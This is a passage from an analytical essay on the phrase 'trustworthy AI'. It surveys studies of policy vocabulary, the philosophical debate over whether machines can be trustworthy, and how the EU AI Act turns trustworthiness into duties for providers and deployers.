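| Robustness | Not among the six shared terms | Among the five commonest | 4 |
| Safety | Not among the six | Among the five commonest | 3 |
| Reliability | Not among the six | Commonest | 3 |

The two studies are compatible because they counted different things. Toney-Wails and colleagues searched the abstracts of every kind of AI paper. Mehrotra and colleagues seem to have counted only the terms that authors connected with trustworthiness, since the word "safety" by itself must occur in more than three articles on AI ethics. FAccT's name includes accountability and transparency, so its authors are likely to write about both. Officials' vocabulary is closer to that of the ethics conferences than to that of the engineers who build the systems.

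Mehrotra and colleagues found that in 34 of the 43 articles, the authors did not explicitly check whether their way of assessing trustworthiness worked. They also found that the field confuses trust with trustworthiness. Some authors asked people to rate how much they trusted a system, or recorded how often people followed its advice, while others measured its accuracy. A system could get high trust ratings and still be inaccurate, and researchers lack a good theory of how trust ratings and accuracy are related.

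### Who should trust whom

Reinhardt (2022), in *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics*, analysed about 100 guidelines from governments, companies and research bodies, without counting words. Her sample combined those of five earlier reviews with some newer documents. She wanted to know who should trust, whom or what they should trust, and what would make AI deserve that trust.

The guidelines were meant to win the trust of different groups, often the general public. Those from companies and business associations tended to mention customers, and those on health mentioned doctors. Employees appeared only occasionally. Some guidelines were meant to build trust in developers and designers as well as the technology, and one set of principles was about trust among AI researchers.

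Transparency was prominent among the qualities that the guidelines said would make AI trustworthy, but Reinhardt found no quality that all of them linked to trust. Reliability, safety, accountability, privacy, human rights and economic growth each appeared in some. She complains that the word "trustworthy" has come to cover nearly everything people consider good, and compares this to a mythical "land of plenty" where nobody has to choose. Few of the guidelines discussed conflicts between the qualities they asked for, and few mentioned who had built or paid for a system, which many people would want to know before trusting it.

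Reinhardt's finding doesn't necessarily conflict with the six terms that five governments shared. Reinhardt looked for qualities that authors connected with trust, while Toney-Wails and colleagues looked for any use of a term, in a tenth as many documents from five like-minded countries. For example, a government can ask for privacy without claiming that it makes AI trustworthy.

Her sample also shows how widespread the adoption argument had become by 2022. Most of the guidelines presented trust as a means to something else, usually the benefits of AI. Only a few warned that people might trust AI too much. The sample leans towards documents in English and weights company publicity and government recommendations equally, so it cannot show how much of this thinking came from officials.

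### Stix's five meanings

Stix looked for confusion inside the phrase itself. She argues that "trustworthy AI" runs together at least five meanings:

1. People trust the technology to function properly and safely.
2. The technology is worthy of the trust of the people who use or encounter it.
3. Those people see it as trustworthy.
4. Those people experience it as trustworthy.
5. The technology is worthy of everyone's trust.

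Three of these meanings are about attitudes, and the second and fifth are about whether the technology deserves trust. Stix does not explain how seeing a system as trustworthy differs from experiencing it as trustworthy. Perhaps someone who reads about a chatbot's safety certificate sees the chatbot as trustworthy before using it, and experiences it as trustworthy after a week of polite answers. The difference between the second and fifth meanings matters more in practice. An accurate face recognition system might deserve the trust of the police but not of the journalist they use it to follow.

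None of the five meanings describes an institution, although Stix's comparison with aeroplanes suggests that people trust the institutions behind a machine. She worries that calling the machine "trustworthy" could shift responsibility away from those institutions.

Her warning that the phrase could lose its content applies to companies as well as governments, because nobody has legal control over the phrase and a company can use it as advertising. She proposes, half seriously, writing "trustworthy AI™" to mean the European definition. The distinction matters in one of her examples, from 2021, when the EU and the United States promised at the first meeting of their Trade and Technology Council, in Pittsburgh, to develop "trustworthy AI". They referred to the OECD's Recommendation, which doesn't define the phrase, instead of the EU's own guidelines, which do.

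### Did the European Union set the term?

Stix thinks the European experts did much to spread the phrase "trustworthy AI". She later coordinated the expert group for the Commission, so she is well placed to know its work but is not a neutral judge. Czechia, Luxembourg, Malta and the Netherlands adopted the concept in their own strategies, as might be expected, since the EU had asked its members to cooperate on AI.

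Stix reviewed about a dozen US policy documents and found no version of "trustworthy AI" in any published before the European draft guidelines of December 2018. In 2019 and 2020, the term or a variant appeared in an interim report by a national security commission, an updated research plan, a NIST plan for technical standards and the title of Trump's second executive order on AI.

The dates fit her view but do not prove it. She calls the review preliminary and does not say how she chose the documents. Some documents published after the European draft still lacked the phrase. She concedes in a footnote that nobody can say with certainty whether American officials followed the EU in using the term or arrived at it independently.

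Older uses of "trustworthy" in computing make an independent origin more plausible. In January 2002 Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff that "trustworthy computing" was the company's highest priority, by which he meant mainly that its products should be available, secure and private. In the 2010s, the US National Science Foundation funded cybersecurity research under the title "Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace". Engineers and psychologists were studying trust in automated machines well before the European draft, and Mehrotra and colleagues found AI ethicists still using a 2004 model of such trust.

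An American official in early 2019 could therefore have thought of the word without reading a European document. The request for "trustworthy systems" in Trump's first order sounds like the older language of computer security, and it does not mention fundamental rights or ethical purpose. Influence may also have run towards Europe, since Stix acknowledges that the expert group included researchers from several fields and drew on existing work in those fields.

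The evidence that others took the phrase "trustworthy AI" from the EU is strongest for the OECD's Recommendation, where Smuha reports the borrowing from first-hand knowledge, and, through the Recommendation, for the G20. There is also strong evidence that the idea of attaching a list of requirements to the phrase came from the EU. The EU's influence on the wording used in the United States is unproven, and there is little sign of it in China. Stix found that the Chinese norms of 2021 mention trustworthiness but neither use the phrase "trustworthy AI" nor refer to the EU.

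She also suggested that European law might spread as the phrase had, and offered Canada's draft AI law, which later lapsed, as early evidence.

### What the vagueness is for

Reinhardt and Stix treat vagueness as a fault, but Stamboliev and Christiaens (2024), in *How empty is Trustworthy AI?*, think it was useful. They analysed the EU's 2019 guidelines and the accompanying policy recommendations using the political theorist Ernesto Laclau's idea of an *empty signifier*, a word that people leave open so that groups with different aims can unite behind it. Their example is "sustainability", which people who want greener growth and people who want no growth can both campaign for.

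On this account, lawyers could support the phrase "trustworthy AI" because one of its three components was "lawful", ethicists because another was "ethical", and the AI industry because the third was "robust". The phrase's vagueness allowed the Commission to reconcile ethical and economic aims in one project.

Stamboliev and Christiaens argue that industry was nevertheless the dominant partner, and find three signs of this in the guidelines:

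- Ethics usually comes after innovation, like a fire extinguisher, and the group hoped that trustworthiness would give European companies a competitive advantage.
- The group discussed conflicts between ethical principles but said little about conflicts between ethics and profit.
- The checklist addresses a "you" who could only be a manager, with questions about "your data sets".

Stamboliev and Christiaens are most convincing on the checklist, because any reader can check that point. Their claim that the guidelines put the question of whether to build a system "off the table" goes too far, because the group told organisations not to proceed if they could find no ethically acceptable trade-off. They also match components to groups too neatly. Patients have as much interest in robust software as its makers do, and according to Smuha, the members' disputes often cut across such groups. Stamboliev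 and Christiaens call their reading partial and admit that ethics and industry overlap in practice. Talib, who analysed the same two documents, also looked for the economic values built into their wording.

*The trustification of AI* (Bareis, 2024) describes a similar use of the word, aimed at a larger audience. The paper argues that talk of trustworthy AI wins public acceptance and attracts investment while hiding conflicts between values. For example, a regulator may have to choose between a more accurate system and one that people can understand, but the word "trustworthy" lets politicians promise both.

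Bareis considers the EU's use of the term circular, because AI counts as trustworthy once the EU has regulated it. He also says that the whole European framework lacks a definition of trust. This is true of the AI Act, but the final guidelines of 2019 have a glossary entry for "trust". He is more persuasive when he warns that if the public came to believe officials had chosen a vague word to hide who was winning the argument, it might trust those officials less than if they had never mentioned trust.

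Broniatowski, Joubin and colleagues (2026), in *The epistemologies of trust*, offer a more charitable explanation. They describe trust in AI as a *boundary object*, a term from sociology for something that different groups can work on together although each understands it in its own way. From a discussion among the heads of research institutes at George Washington University, they identified four worldviews:

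- *Technocratic*: trust is a matter of measurement.
- *Relational*: trust is a social contract that depends on people's agency.
- *Critical*: the important question is who has power.
- *Pragmatic*: trust comes from ordinary, everyday checking.

According to the university's Elliott School, Joubin takes the relational view, that trust happens between a user and an application and is not a property of the machine. The four worldviews make some arguments easier to understand. For example, an engineer who reports a lower error rate has not answered a critic who asks why the police should have the system at all. But the evidence is a conversation among colleagues at one American university, so it can't show how common each view is among the officials who write declarations.

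### Why governments favour the word

These researchers disagree about whether a better definition would help. Toney-Wails and colleagues think officials and researchers could agree on shared terms. Broniatowski and colleagues think the lack of a shared definition reflects conflicting worldviews, so any framework has to accommodate several of them. Stamboliev and Christiaens want ethicists to stop seeking consensus and argue openly about what "trustworthy" means.

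Evers's *Talking Past Each Other?* (2024) studies the phrase "ethical AI" rather than "trustworthy AI". It compares what the European Commission, Google and Microsoft published between 2017 and June 2023, distinguishing shared wording from shared meaning. The three largely agreed from 2018 to 2021, while the rules were voluntary, but revealed different preferences once binding law was in prospect. This suggests that the vague wording had hidden a conflict of interests, which defining the term would not have resolved. But Evers studied only two companies and acknowledges that she cannot prove the proposed law caused the change.

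Researchers have suggested four main reasons why governments like the word "trustworthy":

- *Agreement*: people who disagree can all sign a text that contains it.
- *Haste*: governments needed AI policies quickly, and Stix thinks they copied from one another.
- *Appeal*: it is a familiar word for a quality that people admire in each other.
- *Economics*: officials accept the adoption argument.

Of the four reasons, the economic one has the best evidence, because officials have given it themselves, starting with the OECD's committee in 2018. The evidence for agreement is mixed. Metzinger called the European guidelines deliberately vague, but Smuha describes a group trying to be useful to developers. The G20's text shows that copying happened, but not why anyone liked the text they copied. The appeal of the word itself is the hardest reason to test.

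Counting words can't show whether the writers of a text wanted a vague word, ran out of time or copied their neighbours, because the text would be much the same in each case. Drafts, minutes and interviews with the writers would be better evidence.

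## The argument over whether an AI system can be trustworthy

Many critics of the official texts think "trustworthy AI" needs a better definition, but some philosophers think no definition would help, because a machine is not the kind of thing that can be trustworthy.

### The objection

Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Trust differs from reliance because the other party can betray it. Failed reliance is only disappointing.
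2. Only someone with commitments can betray anyone.
3. AI systems have no commitments.
4. Therefore an AI system can be reliable, but it cannot be trustworthy.

The first premise comes from Baier, who argued in 1986 that people who trust someone depend on that person's goodwill and not just on their habits. Later philosophers replaced goodwill with other things, such as a moral duty or, in Katherine Hawley's work, a commitment. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, Durán and Pozzi (2025) call whatever fills this role the "extra factor" and define trust as reliance plus that factor. They point out that it would be strange to expect loyalty from a lamp or an apology from a car.

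On this argument, a machine has no obligations, so it can be neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy, just as a lamp is neither generous nor mean. A swindler is untrustworthy because he has obligations and ignores them. Applying either word to a machine would be what philosophers call a *category mistake*.

Thomas Metzinger had the same argument in mind when he called the European expert group's phrase "trustworthy AI" nonsense in 2019. In the extracts from his article that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre published, he adds that an untrustworthy government or company can behave unethically more effectively if it has good, robust AI. A secret police force, for example, would be more dangerous with software that identified its targets accurately.

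Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, developed the objection at greater length by testing AI against three accounts of trust. On the affective account, the trusted party acts out of goodwill. On the normative account, the trusted party ought to do what is expected and deserves blame for failing. AI fails both tests because it has no motives and nobody can hold it responsible. On the rational account, trusting someone only means calculating that they will probably do as expected. AI passes that test, but Ryan thinks this account describes reliance, not trust. He would therefore replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI" or drop the phrase.

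Freiman reviews the history of these criticisms in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (2022) and predicts, correctly so far, that people will keep using the phrase anyway.

### Who gets the blame

Critics also worry that calling a machine trustworthy makes it easier for people to escape responsibility. *In AI We Trust* says this "diverts responsibility from those developing and using them". The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, whom Durán and Pozzi quote, expects malicious companies to avoid liability by blaming a system's characteristics, such as its autonomy. Lewis, Marsh and Pitt complain in *AI vs "AI"*, an article in Technology and Society, that companies advertise AI as trustworthy but also describe it as "beyond the control" of its creators once it is on the market, which gives them an excuse when it goes wrong.

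A Canadian case shows that the worry is realistic. A chatbot on Air Canada's website gave a passenger wrong information about discounts for people travelling to a funeral. When he asked for a refund, the airline denied that it was liable for the chatbot's answer. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. It rejected the argument and ordered the airline to compensate him.

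The case also suggests that the phrase "trustworthy AI" matters less than the critics fear. The airline did not need the phrase to make its excuse, and the tribunal easily identified who was responsible. Freiman describes a slower danger, that if people get used to assigning responsibility to things that cannot bear it, the institutions for accountability and liability will decay. This claim is harder to test because many other things affect those institutions.

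Durán and Pozzi report a related fear about medicine. If patients come to think that "trustworthy" just means "accurate", they may trust a doctor less than a program that makes fewer mistakes, and forget that only the doctor can care what happens to them.

### Could a machine have commitments?

Some defenders of the phrase reject the premise that AI systems have no commitments. Starke and colleagues, whose work Durán and Pozzi summarise, say that AI has a minimal kind of agency. They borrow the French sociologist Bruno Latour's example of a Berlin key that a resident cannot take out of the lock without locking the door. The key helps enforce a rule, so in a weak sense it acts. Chen similarly claims that AI systems have "derived intentionality" because people made them for a purpose.

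Durán and Pozzi ask how minimal this agency is, and whether such a system would be as accountable as a person. The Berlin key gives little support to the idea that an AI system can be trustworthy, because nobody would feel that the key had let them down if a burglar got in through the window.

Another proposal derives an AI system's obligations from its function. A program for detecting tumours ought to detect tumours, and it is trustworthy if it does so reliably. This account does not appeal to feelings, but some systems have functions that work against their users. A betting app may reliably keep a gambler up late betting, but he would be unwise to trust it.

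The premise is harder to defend than it was in 2019 because modern chatbots can write "I promise". *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) points out that AI safety researchers disagree about whether AI is something people can properly trust. Researchers writing about Anthropic's model Claude discuss it as if it were a person, whereas the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a "Scientist AI" whose safety depends on its not being an agent. *Honesty and Its Limits* argues that a safety argument that depends on preventing agency cannot also depend on the system's honesty. Governments risk the same inconsistency if they credit AI with commitments when they call it trustworthy and then insist that it is only a tool.

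*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) requires a trustworthy agent to act intentionally, and to understand and take account of the norms that govern its behaviour. It must also be clear who is accountable for what the agent does. A future machine might meet the conditions about intention and norms, but that would not settle who should pay the victims of its mistakes.

The premise that AI has no commitments still holds in the sense officials need. Whatever goes on inside a chatbot, nobody can hold it to a promise, because it has no money to pay a fine and no licence to lose.

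### A separate kind of trust for AI

Other philosophers accept that machines have no goodwill but deny that trust in machines requires it. For example, Ferrario and colleagues say that a doctor trusts a diagnostic program when she relies on it and no longer checks its performance. Durán and Pozzi doubt that this differs from reliance, and their doubt seems right, since people rely on their kitchen floors for decades without checking them.

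A more ambitious reply is to use two concepts of trust, one for people and one for AI. Its defenders start from the purpose of the phrase "trustworthy AI", which is to let officials ask for more than good performance. The European expert group, for example, listed seven requirements, and accuracy is only part of one of them.

Software that detects skin cancer shows why people might want an AI system to be more than reliable. Some programs have matched or outperformed dermatologists in tests but done worse on darker skin, partly because they were trained on too few pictures of it. The programs may also be unable to explain a diagnosis, and it may be unclear who is responsible for a wrong one. On the two-concept view, an AI system is trustworthy if it is reliable and if its design and use also respect values such as fairness, transparency and human autonomy.

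Defenders say that this is still a kind of trust because it has three things in common with trust between people:

- Both start from reliability.
- Both need an ethical element in addition to reliability.
- Both give some assurance to people who are vulnerable and cannot be sure what will happen.

They want a special kind of trust for AI, but not for lifts and thermostats, because they think AI operates with little guidance, often in ways that nobody can follow, and makes or influences serious decisions.

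This reply answers the charge of nonsense, since officials can give "trustworthy" a technical meaning that differs from its everyday one, as physicists did with "work". But members of the public don't read the official definitions. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review by Everett and colleagues, finds that people's trust in AI includes guesses about its intentions as well as its reliability. A patient who hears that a program is trustworthy may think it intends to act in her interest.

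The two-concept reply also does little to address responsibility. Its defenders argue that if officials widened the meaning of "reliable" to include ethics, they might leave ethics to engineers as a design problem, but widening the meaning of "trustworthy" carries the same risk. In the skin cancer case, the manufacturer, not the program, chose the pictures and could have looked for more.

Viehoff's *Making Trust Safe for AI?* (2023) gives a better reason to apply the word to machines. If people can trust only agents, they can distrust only agents, and a woman who says she distrusts the camera outside her flat is making a category mistake too. A critic could answer that she really distrusts whoever is watching, but she may not know who that is, and she still needs a way to express her suspicion.

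### Trust in the people behind the system

Other philosophers say that "trustworthy AI" is shorthand. When people call a translation careful, they mean that the translator took care. In the same way, someone who calls a system trustworthy may mean that its makers and operators are trustworthy.

Durán and Pozzi describe two versions of this view. For Sutrop, people who talk about trusting AI are really talking about trusting the individuals and institutions that develop, deploy and use it. Nickel thinks a doctor can give a program some of her discretion, for instance to estimate which patients will need intensive care after surgery. The doctor then expects the program to work as it should, but its designers and developers are obliged to make sure it does.

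Durán and Pozzi object that systems that learn can behave in ways their developers did not foresee, so it isn't obvious that trust in the system amounts to trust in the developers. That unpredictability is a good reason not to accuse developers of lying whenever a system fails, but a weaker reason to excuse them from responsibility. People expect a farmer to mend the fence even though he can't foresee everything his bull will do. Similarly, others can hold a company to account for deciding to release a program whose behaviour it cannot predict.

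The shorthand view fits well with *(E)-Trust and Its Function* (2023), which argues that trust is useful because the trusted party can respond to it. Institutions can do this, while narrow AI systems, which do one kind of task, cannot. For example, a hospital that knows its patients depend on it can hire more staff, but a scanner can't respond to that dependence.

The main difficulty is working out which people to trust, since a hospital's software may involve a model developer, a medical software company, the hospital and a regulator. *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability* (Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues, 2026) treats trustworthiness as a property of the whole network of people and machines. Douglas, summarising a paper he wrote with Duenser, says that the people who design and use a system matter as much as the system itself. These accounts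 are probably accurate descriptions, but they are an awkward basis for law, because if everyone in the network is responsible, each can blame the others.

In *A Network Approach to Public Trust in Generative AI*, McIntyre, Conover and Russo (2025) extend the network further to include politicians, the media and universities. They conclude that policymakers who want trustworthy AI must first restore public trust in democratic institutions. That would take a long time, and it is a good idea only where the institutions deserve trust.

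### Well-placed trust

Onora O'Neill's advice to trust the trustworthy and not the rest holds however this dispute is settled, because it applies to relying on a machine as much as to trusting its maker. People are better off when they depend on either one to the extent that it deserves.

Maggetti (2026), in *Reciprocal Trust and Distrust in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, sets out the four possible combinations:

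| | The system deserves trust | The system does not deserve trust |
|---|---|---|
| People trust it | Warranted trust: people use a good system and can supervise it lightly | Unwarranted trust: errors go unnoticed |
| People distrust it | Unwarranted distrust: people miss the benefits of a good system | Warranted distrust: people check its results or refuse to use it |

A government that simply persuades the public to trust AI helps people who were avoiding a good system but harms people who were right to avoid a bad one. The adoption argument covers only the first group. A government that publishes good evidence about each system can help both groups, although adoption may fall.

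Busuioc and Maggetti write in *AI Governance and (Dis)Trust* that research on trust in AI offers many "levers" for increasing trust, often without regard to whether the systems deserve it. In *AI systems should be trustworthy, not trusted* (2025), Zanotti argues that responsible design should not aim for actual trust, because trust depends on many things that have little to do with the system's quality. Hasselbalch and Søe also want to shift the emphasis from trust to trustworthiness, which they define as being competent to do what someone trusts you to do and committed to doing it.

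Evidence helps only if people can use it. As Reinhardt notes, O'Neill argued in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures that some kinds of transparency may even spread mistrust. Most patients would learn almost nothing from a 300-page technical report on a diagnostic program. They would learn more from one number, such as how often the program misses a cancer, and the name of someone independent who checked it.

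Reinhardt, whose survey of guidelines found hardly any agreement on what makes AI trustworthy, makes several proposals of her own:

- *Keep trust and trustworthiness apart.* Reinhardt thinks that giving an assistant a human voice may make it less worthy of trust, because nobody should lure people into trusting.
- *Accept that people may refuse.* Developers can earn trust, but the public still has to grant it. Respect for people's autonomy includes letting them say no to a good system.
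- *Settle conflicts between principles.* Officials could shorten the list, rank the principles, or reconsider whether "trustworthy" is the right word for AI.
- *Build distrust into institutions.* Democracies divide power because they do not assume that rulers are good. Binding standards and compulsory audits would apply the same caution to AI.

The last proposal is the strongest because it protects people who have never thought about AI and people who trust it too easily. It would also work whether or not an AI system can be trustworthy. Reinhardt warns that calls for more trust can be a way to avoid strict laws.

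Audits of the technology have limits, however. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (2025) argues that people can be right to distrust a well-designed system if those who use it have interests opposed to theirs. Even if an employer's software might measure tiredness very accurately, an employee could reasonably fear that the boss will use the results to decide whom to dismiss.

### When the machine does the trusting

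Maggetti also asks when AI systems should trust people. He means that a system can treat human instructions as more or less dependable, and that the effects resemble those of trust and distrust. He does not claim that machines have feelings or consciousness. He illustrates his point with two historical events and an imaginary AI system.

In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that the alarm was false. Sunlight on clouds had triggered it. In Maggetti's version, an autonomous system does Petrov's job, treats the alarm as real and begins a nuclear response.

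At Chernobyl in 1986, operators withdrew most of the reactor's control rods and disabled automatic shutdown circuits to finish a test. In Maggetti's version, an AI system detects the danger but is only allowed to give advice. The supervisor silences the alarm, and the reactor explodes.

Maggetti concludes that lawmakers should decide who has the final say by asking which mistake would cost more:

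| Setting | Costlier mistake | Who has the final say | Rules he suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch warnings | Acting on a false alarm | People | Independent confirmation, alerts that show uncertainty, protected time to think |
| Reactors and chemical plants | Missing a real danger | The AI system | A shutdown that operators cannot override, with limits that only the regulator can change |

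This rule is useful, but less so when either mistake can cause serious harm. A car may kill its passengers by braking for a shadow on a motorway, or kill a pedestrian by failing to brake.

The examples are thought experiments, so they show what could follow from certain rules, not how often it would. Maggetti checked whether they were plausible by asking three chatbots a short question about each, and their answers largely matched his view. This is weak support, because the chatbots were presumably trained on the same well-known accounts of Petrov and Chernobyl.

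His proposals do not depend on the idea that machines trust people. He compares the AI shutdown to a relief valve, which releases pressure whatever the operator wants, and nobody says a valve distrusts the operator. The duties would also fall on people, with suppliers required to make the software display its uncertainty and plant managers required to keep the shutdown working.

### Choosing the subject of a duty

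The objection holds for one meaning of "trustworthy AI". Baier's distinction between trust and reliance is sound, and although companies and public bodies can have commitments as individuals do, current AI systems have none that anyone can enforce. A machine therefore can't be trustworthy in the way that a neighbour can. The phrase still makes sense when officials give it a technical meaning or use it to say that the people responsible for a system are trustworthy.

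In *The Legal Life of Trust*, Angel argues that policymakers moved trust from companies to systems when they adopted the term "trustworthy AI". Earlier, scholars of privacy law had wanted companies that hold personal data to owe their users duties similar to those a lawyer owes a client, and online platforms had set up "Trust & Safety" teams. In both cases, trust concerned an organisation that a court could name. In Angel's view, technical audits and benchmarks reinforce the change because they measure the system's performance and not the company's behaviour.

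She thinks this hides differences in power and makes vulnerability look like a matter of technical error. For example, a town might depend on one company's assistant for its news, school lessons and job applications. The assistant could pass every accuracy test while the company raised its prices or favoured a political party.

Angel's criticism fits the phrase "trustworthy AI" better than it fits some of the texts that use it. The OECD's principles assign nearly all their tasks to people and organisations, and the European experts extended trustworthiness to everyone involved. Her criticism closely fits the American statute on NIST's work, however, because Congress asked for ways to assess how trustworthy *systems* are. Applying the word to companies again would not satisfy her. She notes that critics accused the earlier privacy proposals of making corporate power look legitimate, and she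 wants regulators to look at the wider system that produces that power.

For someone drafting a law, the philosophical positions differ less than they seem to:

| If this view is right | What the word should describe | What the drafter could write |
|---|---|---|
| Only agents with commitments can be trustworthy | People and organisations; systems are "reliable" | "The manufacturer must test the software on all skin types and publish the error rates" |
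| AI has its own kind of trustworthiness | Systems, with a definition in the text | The same duty, plus a list of the properties that count |
| "Trustworthy AI" is shorthand for the people behind it | People and organisations | The same duty, plus a rule dividing responsibility between manufacturer and hospital |
| Some AI systems have a minimal kind of agency | Possibly systems | The same duty, because a fine on the software would punish nobody |

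In every row the manufacturer has to do something. The sentence "skin cancer software must be trustworthy" leaves out who must make it so. Replacing "trustworthy" with "reliable" would make the sentence easier to test, but it still wouldn't name who is responsible.

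## How the European Union turned the word into legal duties

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 assigns duties to named parties in more detail than any other law on trustworthy AI. It keeps trustworthy AI as its aim but states almost every duty without using the word "trustworthy".

### From an "ecosystem of trust" to a statute

The European Commission's White Paper on AI, published in February 2020, relied heavily on the argument that people must trust AI before they will adopt it. Laux and colleagues point out that the Commission called trustworthiness a "prerequisite" for the uptake of AI in Europe and saw lack of trust as a main factor holding it back. The Commission also wanted public services, especially hospitals and transport, to start using AI rapidly. Patients and passengers often can't choose another provider, so many of them would encounter AI whether they trusted it or not.

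Under the Commission's plan for an "ecosystem of trust", only high-risk uses of AI would face binding requirements, on matters such as training data, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. A use would normally be high-risk only if both the sector and the use itself were risky, but the Commission wanted to treat recruitment as high-risk in every sector. Companies with other systems could choose to meet the requirements and earn a quality label marking their products as trustworthy.

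The Commission dropped the label when it proposed the AI Act in April 2021. It proposed to ban a few practices, place strict requirements on high-risk systems, make companies disclose some uses, such as chatbots, and leave most other AI alone. According to the preamble, high-risk systems should pass a check before sale "to ensure a high level of trustworthiness".

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, negotiated over the text until December 2023 and adopted it in June 2024. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its duties were to start later.

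### Where the word stands in the Act

The first sentence of the law, in *Article 1* on the European Commission's website, states that the Act's purpose is to improve the EU's internal market and "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence", while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 1 of the 2021 proposal did not mention trust or state a purpose, so the legislators gave the word a more prominent place than the Commission had.

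The term has little legal effect in the statement of purpose. A court can use the purpose to interpret an unclear article, but the purpose itself imposes no duty on companies. The sentence also makes uptake of AI a separate aim of the law, alongside protection, as the adoption argument would suggest.

Article 3 of the original Act defines 68 terms, but not "trustworthy". In *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment of Trust* (2024), Ho and Caals count more than 20 uses of "trustworthy" and related words such as "trust" and "entrust". Most are in the recitals, the numbered paragraphs in which EU legislators explain their reasons. Recitals guide judges but create no duties.

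Three recitals show how the legislators understood the word:

- *Recital 7*, on the European Commission's website, asks that the common rules for high-risk systems take account of the expert group's 2019 guidelines.
- *Recital 27*, on the website artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the group's seven requirements but calls them "non-binding ethical principles". They should inform the design of AI models "when possible", and codes of conduct.
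- *Recital 165*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, hopes that makers of lower-risk systems will follow the high-risk rules voluntarily, which may lead to more "ethical and trustworthy AI".

Recital 27 refers to the group's seven requirements as "principles". The Act uses "requirements" for its own rules on high-risk systems.

### The seven requirements and Articles 9 to 15

Articles 9 to 15 set out the requirements for high-risk systems. These requirements overlap with the 2019 list but follow the order in which a company might build and document a product.

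| Requirement of 2019 | Counterpart in Articles 9 to 15 | What is elsewhere or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14: people must be able to oversee the system, override it and stop it | Article 26 makes the organisation using the system assign this to competent people |
| Technical robustness and safety | Article 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity; Article 9: risk management | Little is missing |
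| Privacy and data governance | Article 10: suitable, relevant and well-documented data | Privacy is mostly left to the EU's data protection law |
| Transparency | Articles 11 to 13: technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions for the organisation using the system | Duties to inform the people affected are in Articles 26, 50 and 86 |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Article 10: checking data for bias and correcting it | No duty to involve the people affected in the design |
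| Societal and environmental well-being | None | Article 95 encourages voluntary codes |
| Accountability | Articles 9, 11 and 12 produce records that others can inspect | Quality management, complaints and fines are in later articles; the Act gives no right to compensation |

Societal and environmental well-being is therefore the only one of the seven requirements with no binding counterpart for high-risk systems. Article 9 requires providers to consider risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but they need not consider whether a system uses too much electricity or makes elections less fair unless one of those risks is also involved. The closest binding rule requires providers to report serious incidents, including serious harm to the environment, but it applies only after the harm has occurred.

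Article 9 also limits the risks a provider must deal with, including risks to rights, to those it can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If every large employer in a town buys the same hiring software, someone it ranks badly may be rejected by all of them. Each copy might still comply with the Act, because the harm comes from how many employers use the software.

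Many of these articles make the system the subject. *Article 14*, on the website artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Read alone, this rule would have the same fault as "skin cancer software must be trustworthy", because it doesn't say who is responsible. Article 16 makes the *provider*, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, responsible for meeting the requirements. Article 26 gives separate duties to the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system in its work. The law therefore uses the system reading for the properties it requires and the institutional reading for the duties it assigns.

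### How a provider shows that a system complies

The provider does most of the work, in roughly this order.

1. **Classify the system.** A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or is itself such a product. It can also be high-risk because it belongs to one of the eight areas in Annex III, a list that includes biometrics, education, employment, credit and law enforcement. A provider can decide that a listed system poses no significant risk, but it has to write down its reasons and register the system. It can't use this exception for a system that profiles people.
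2. **Manage the risks.** The provider identifies known and foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse. It removes or reduces them by design as far as technically feasible, adds safeguards against those that remain, and gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training.
3. **Test.** The provider tests the system before selling it, against measures and thresholds that it has set in advance.
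4. **Judge what is left.** The remaining risk from each hazard, and the overall risk, must be such that it "is judged to be acceptable", in the words of *Article 9*, on the European Commission's website.
5. **Document.** The provider describes the system, its data, its tests and its risk management in a technical file. It also sets up a quality management system, meaning written procedures and named responsibilities for keeping products compliant.
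6. **Carry out a conformity assessment.** Depending on the type of system, the provider checks its own work or has an outside body check it.
7. **Declare and mark.** The provider signs a declaration that the system complies and adds the *CE marking*, the same two letters that appear on toys and toasters in Europe. It enters most Annex III systems in an EU database.
8. **Keep watching.** The provider collects information on how the system performs in use, updates its risk management and reports serious incidents.

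Article 9 of the AI Act requires the remaining risk to be judged acceptable but does not specify who judges it. The provider runs the risk management, so in practice the provider judges first. Suppose that a company's software misses two tumours in every hundred. Article 9 sets no maximum miss rate, but it requires the company to reduce the rate as far as technically feasible and then decide whether it can sell the software.

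The 2021 proposal would have required providers to eliminate or reduce risks by design "as far as possible". The legislators also loosened this wording to "technically feasible", which gives a company more room to argue that it has done enough, although the phrase doesn't mention cost.

#### Who checks

For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including employment, education and credit, the provider does the whole assessment itself. *Article 43*, on the European Commission's website, states that this procedure doesn't involve a *notified body*, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. Under *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the provider confirms that its quality management system follows the law, compares its technical file with the requirements, and checks that its design process matches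 the file.

Biometric systems, such as those for face recognition, are the exception, because their providers can assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or, where the Commission has written them, equivalent "common specifications". Otherwise a notified body must examine the system. If the police or immigration authorities will use it, a public supervisory authority examines it instead.

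For AI in regulated products, the provider follows the procedure that the product law already requires. If a scanner needs assessment by a notified body (an independent assessor) as a medical device, its AI is checked at the same time. The EU clarified in 2026 that adding AI to a product doesn't by itself require the manufacturer to get an outside assessment.

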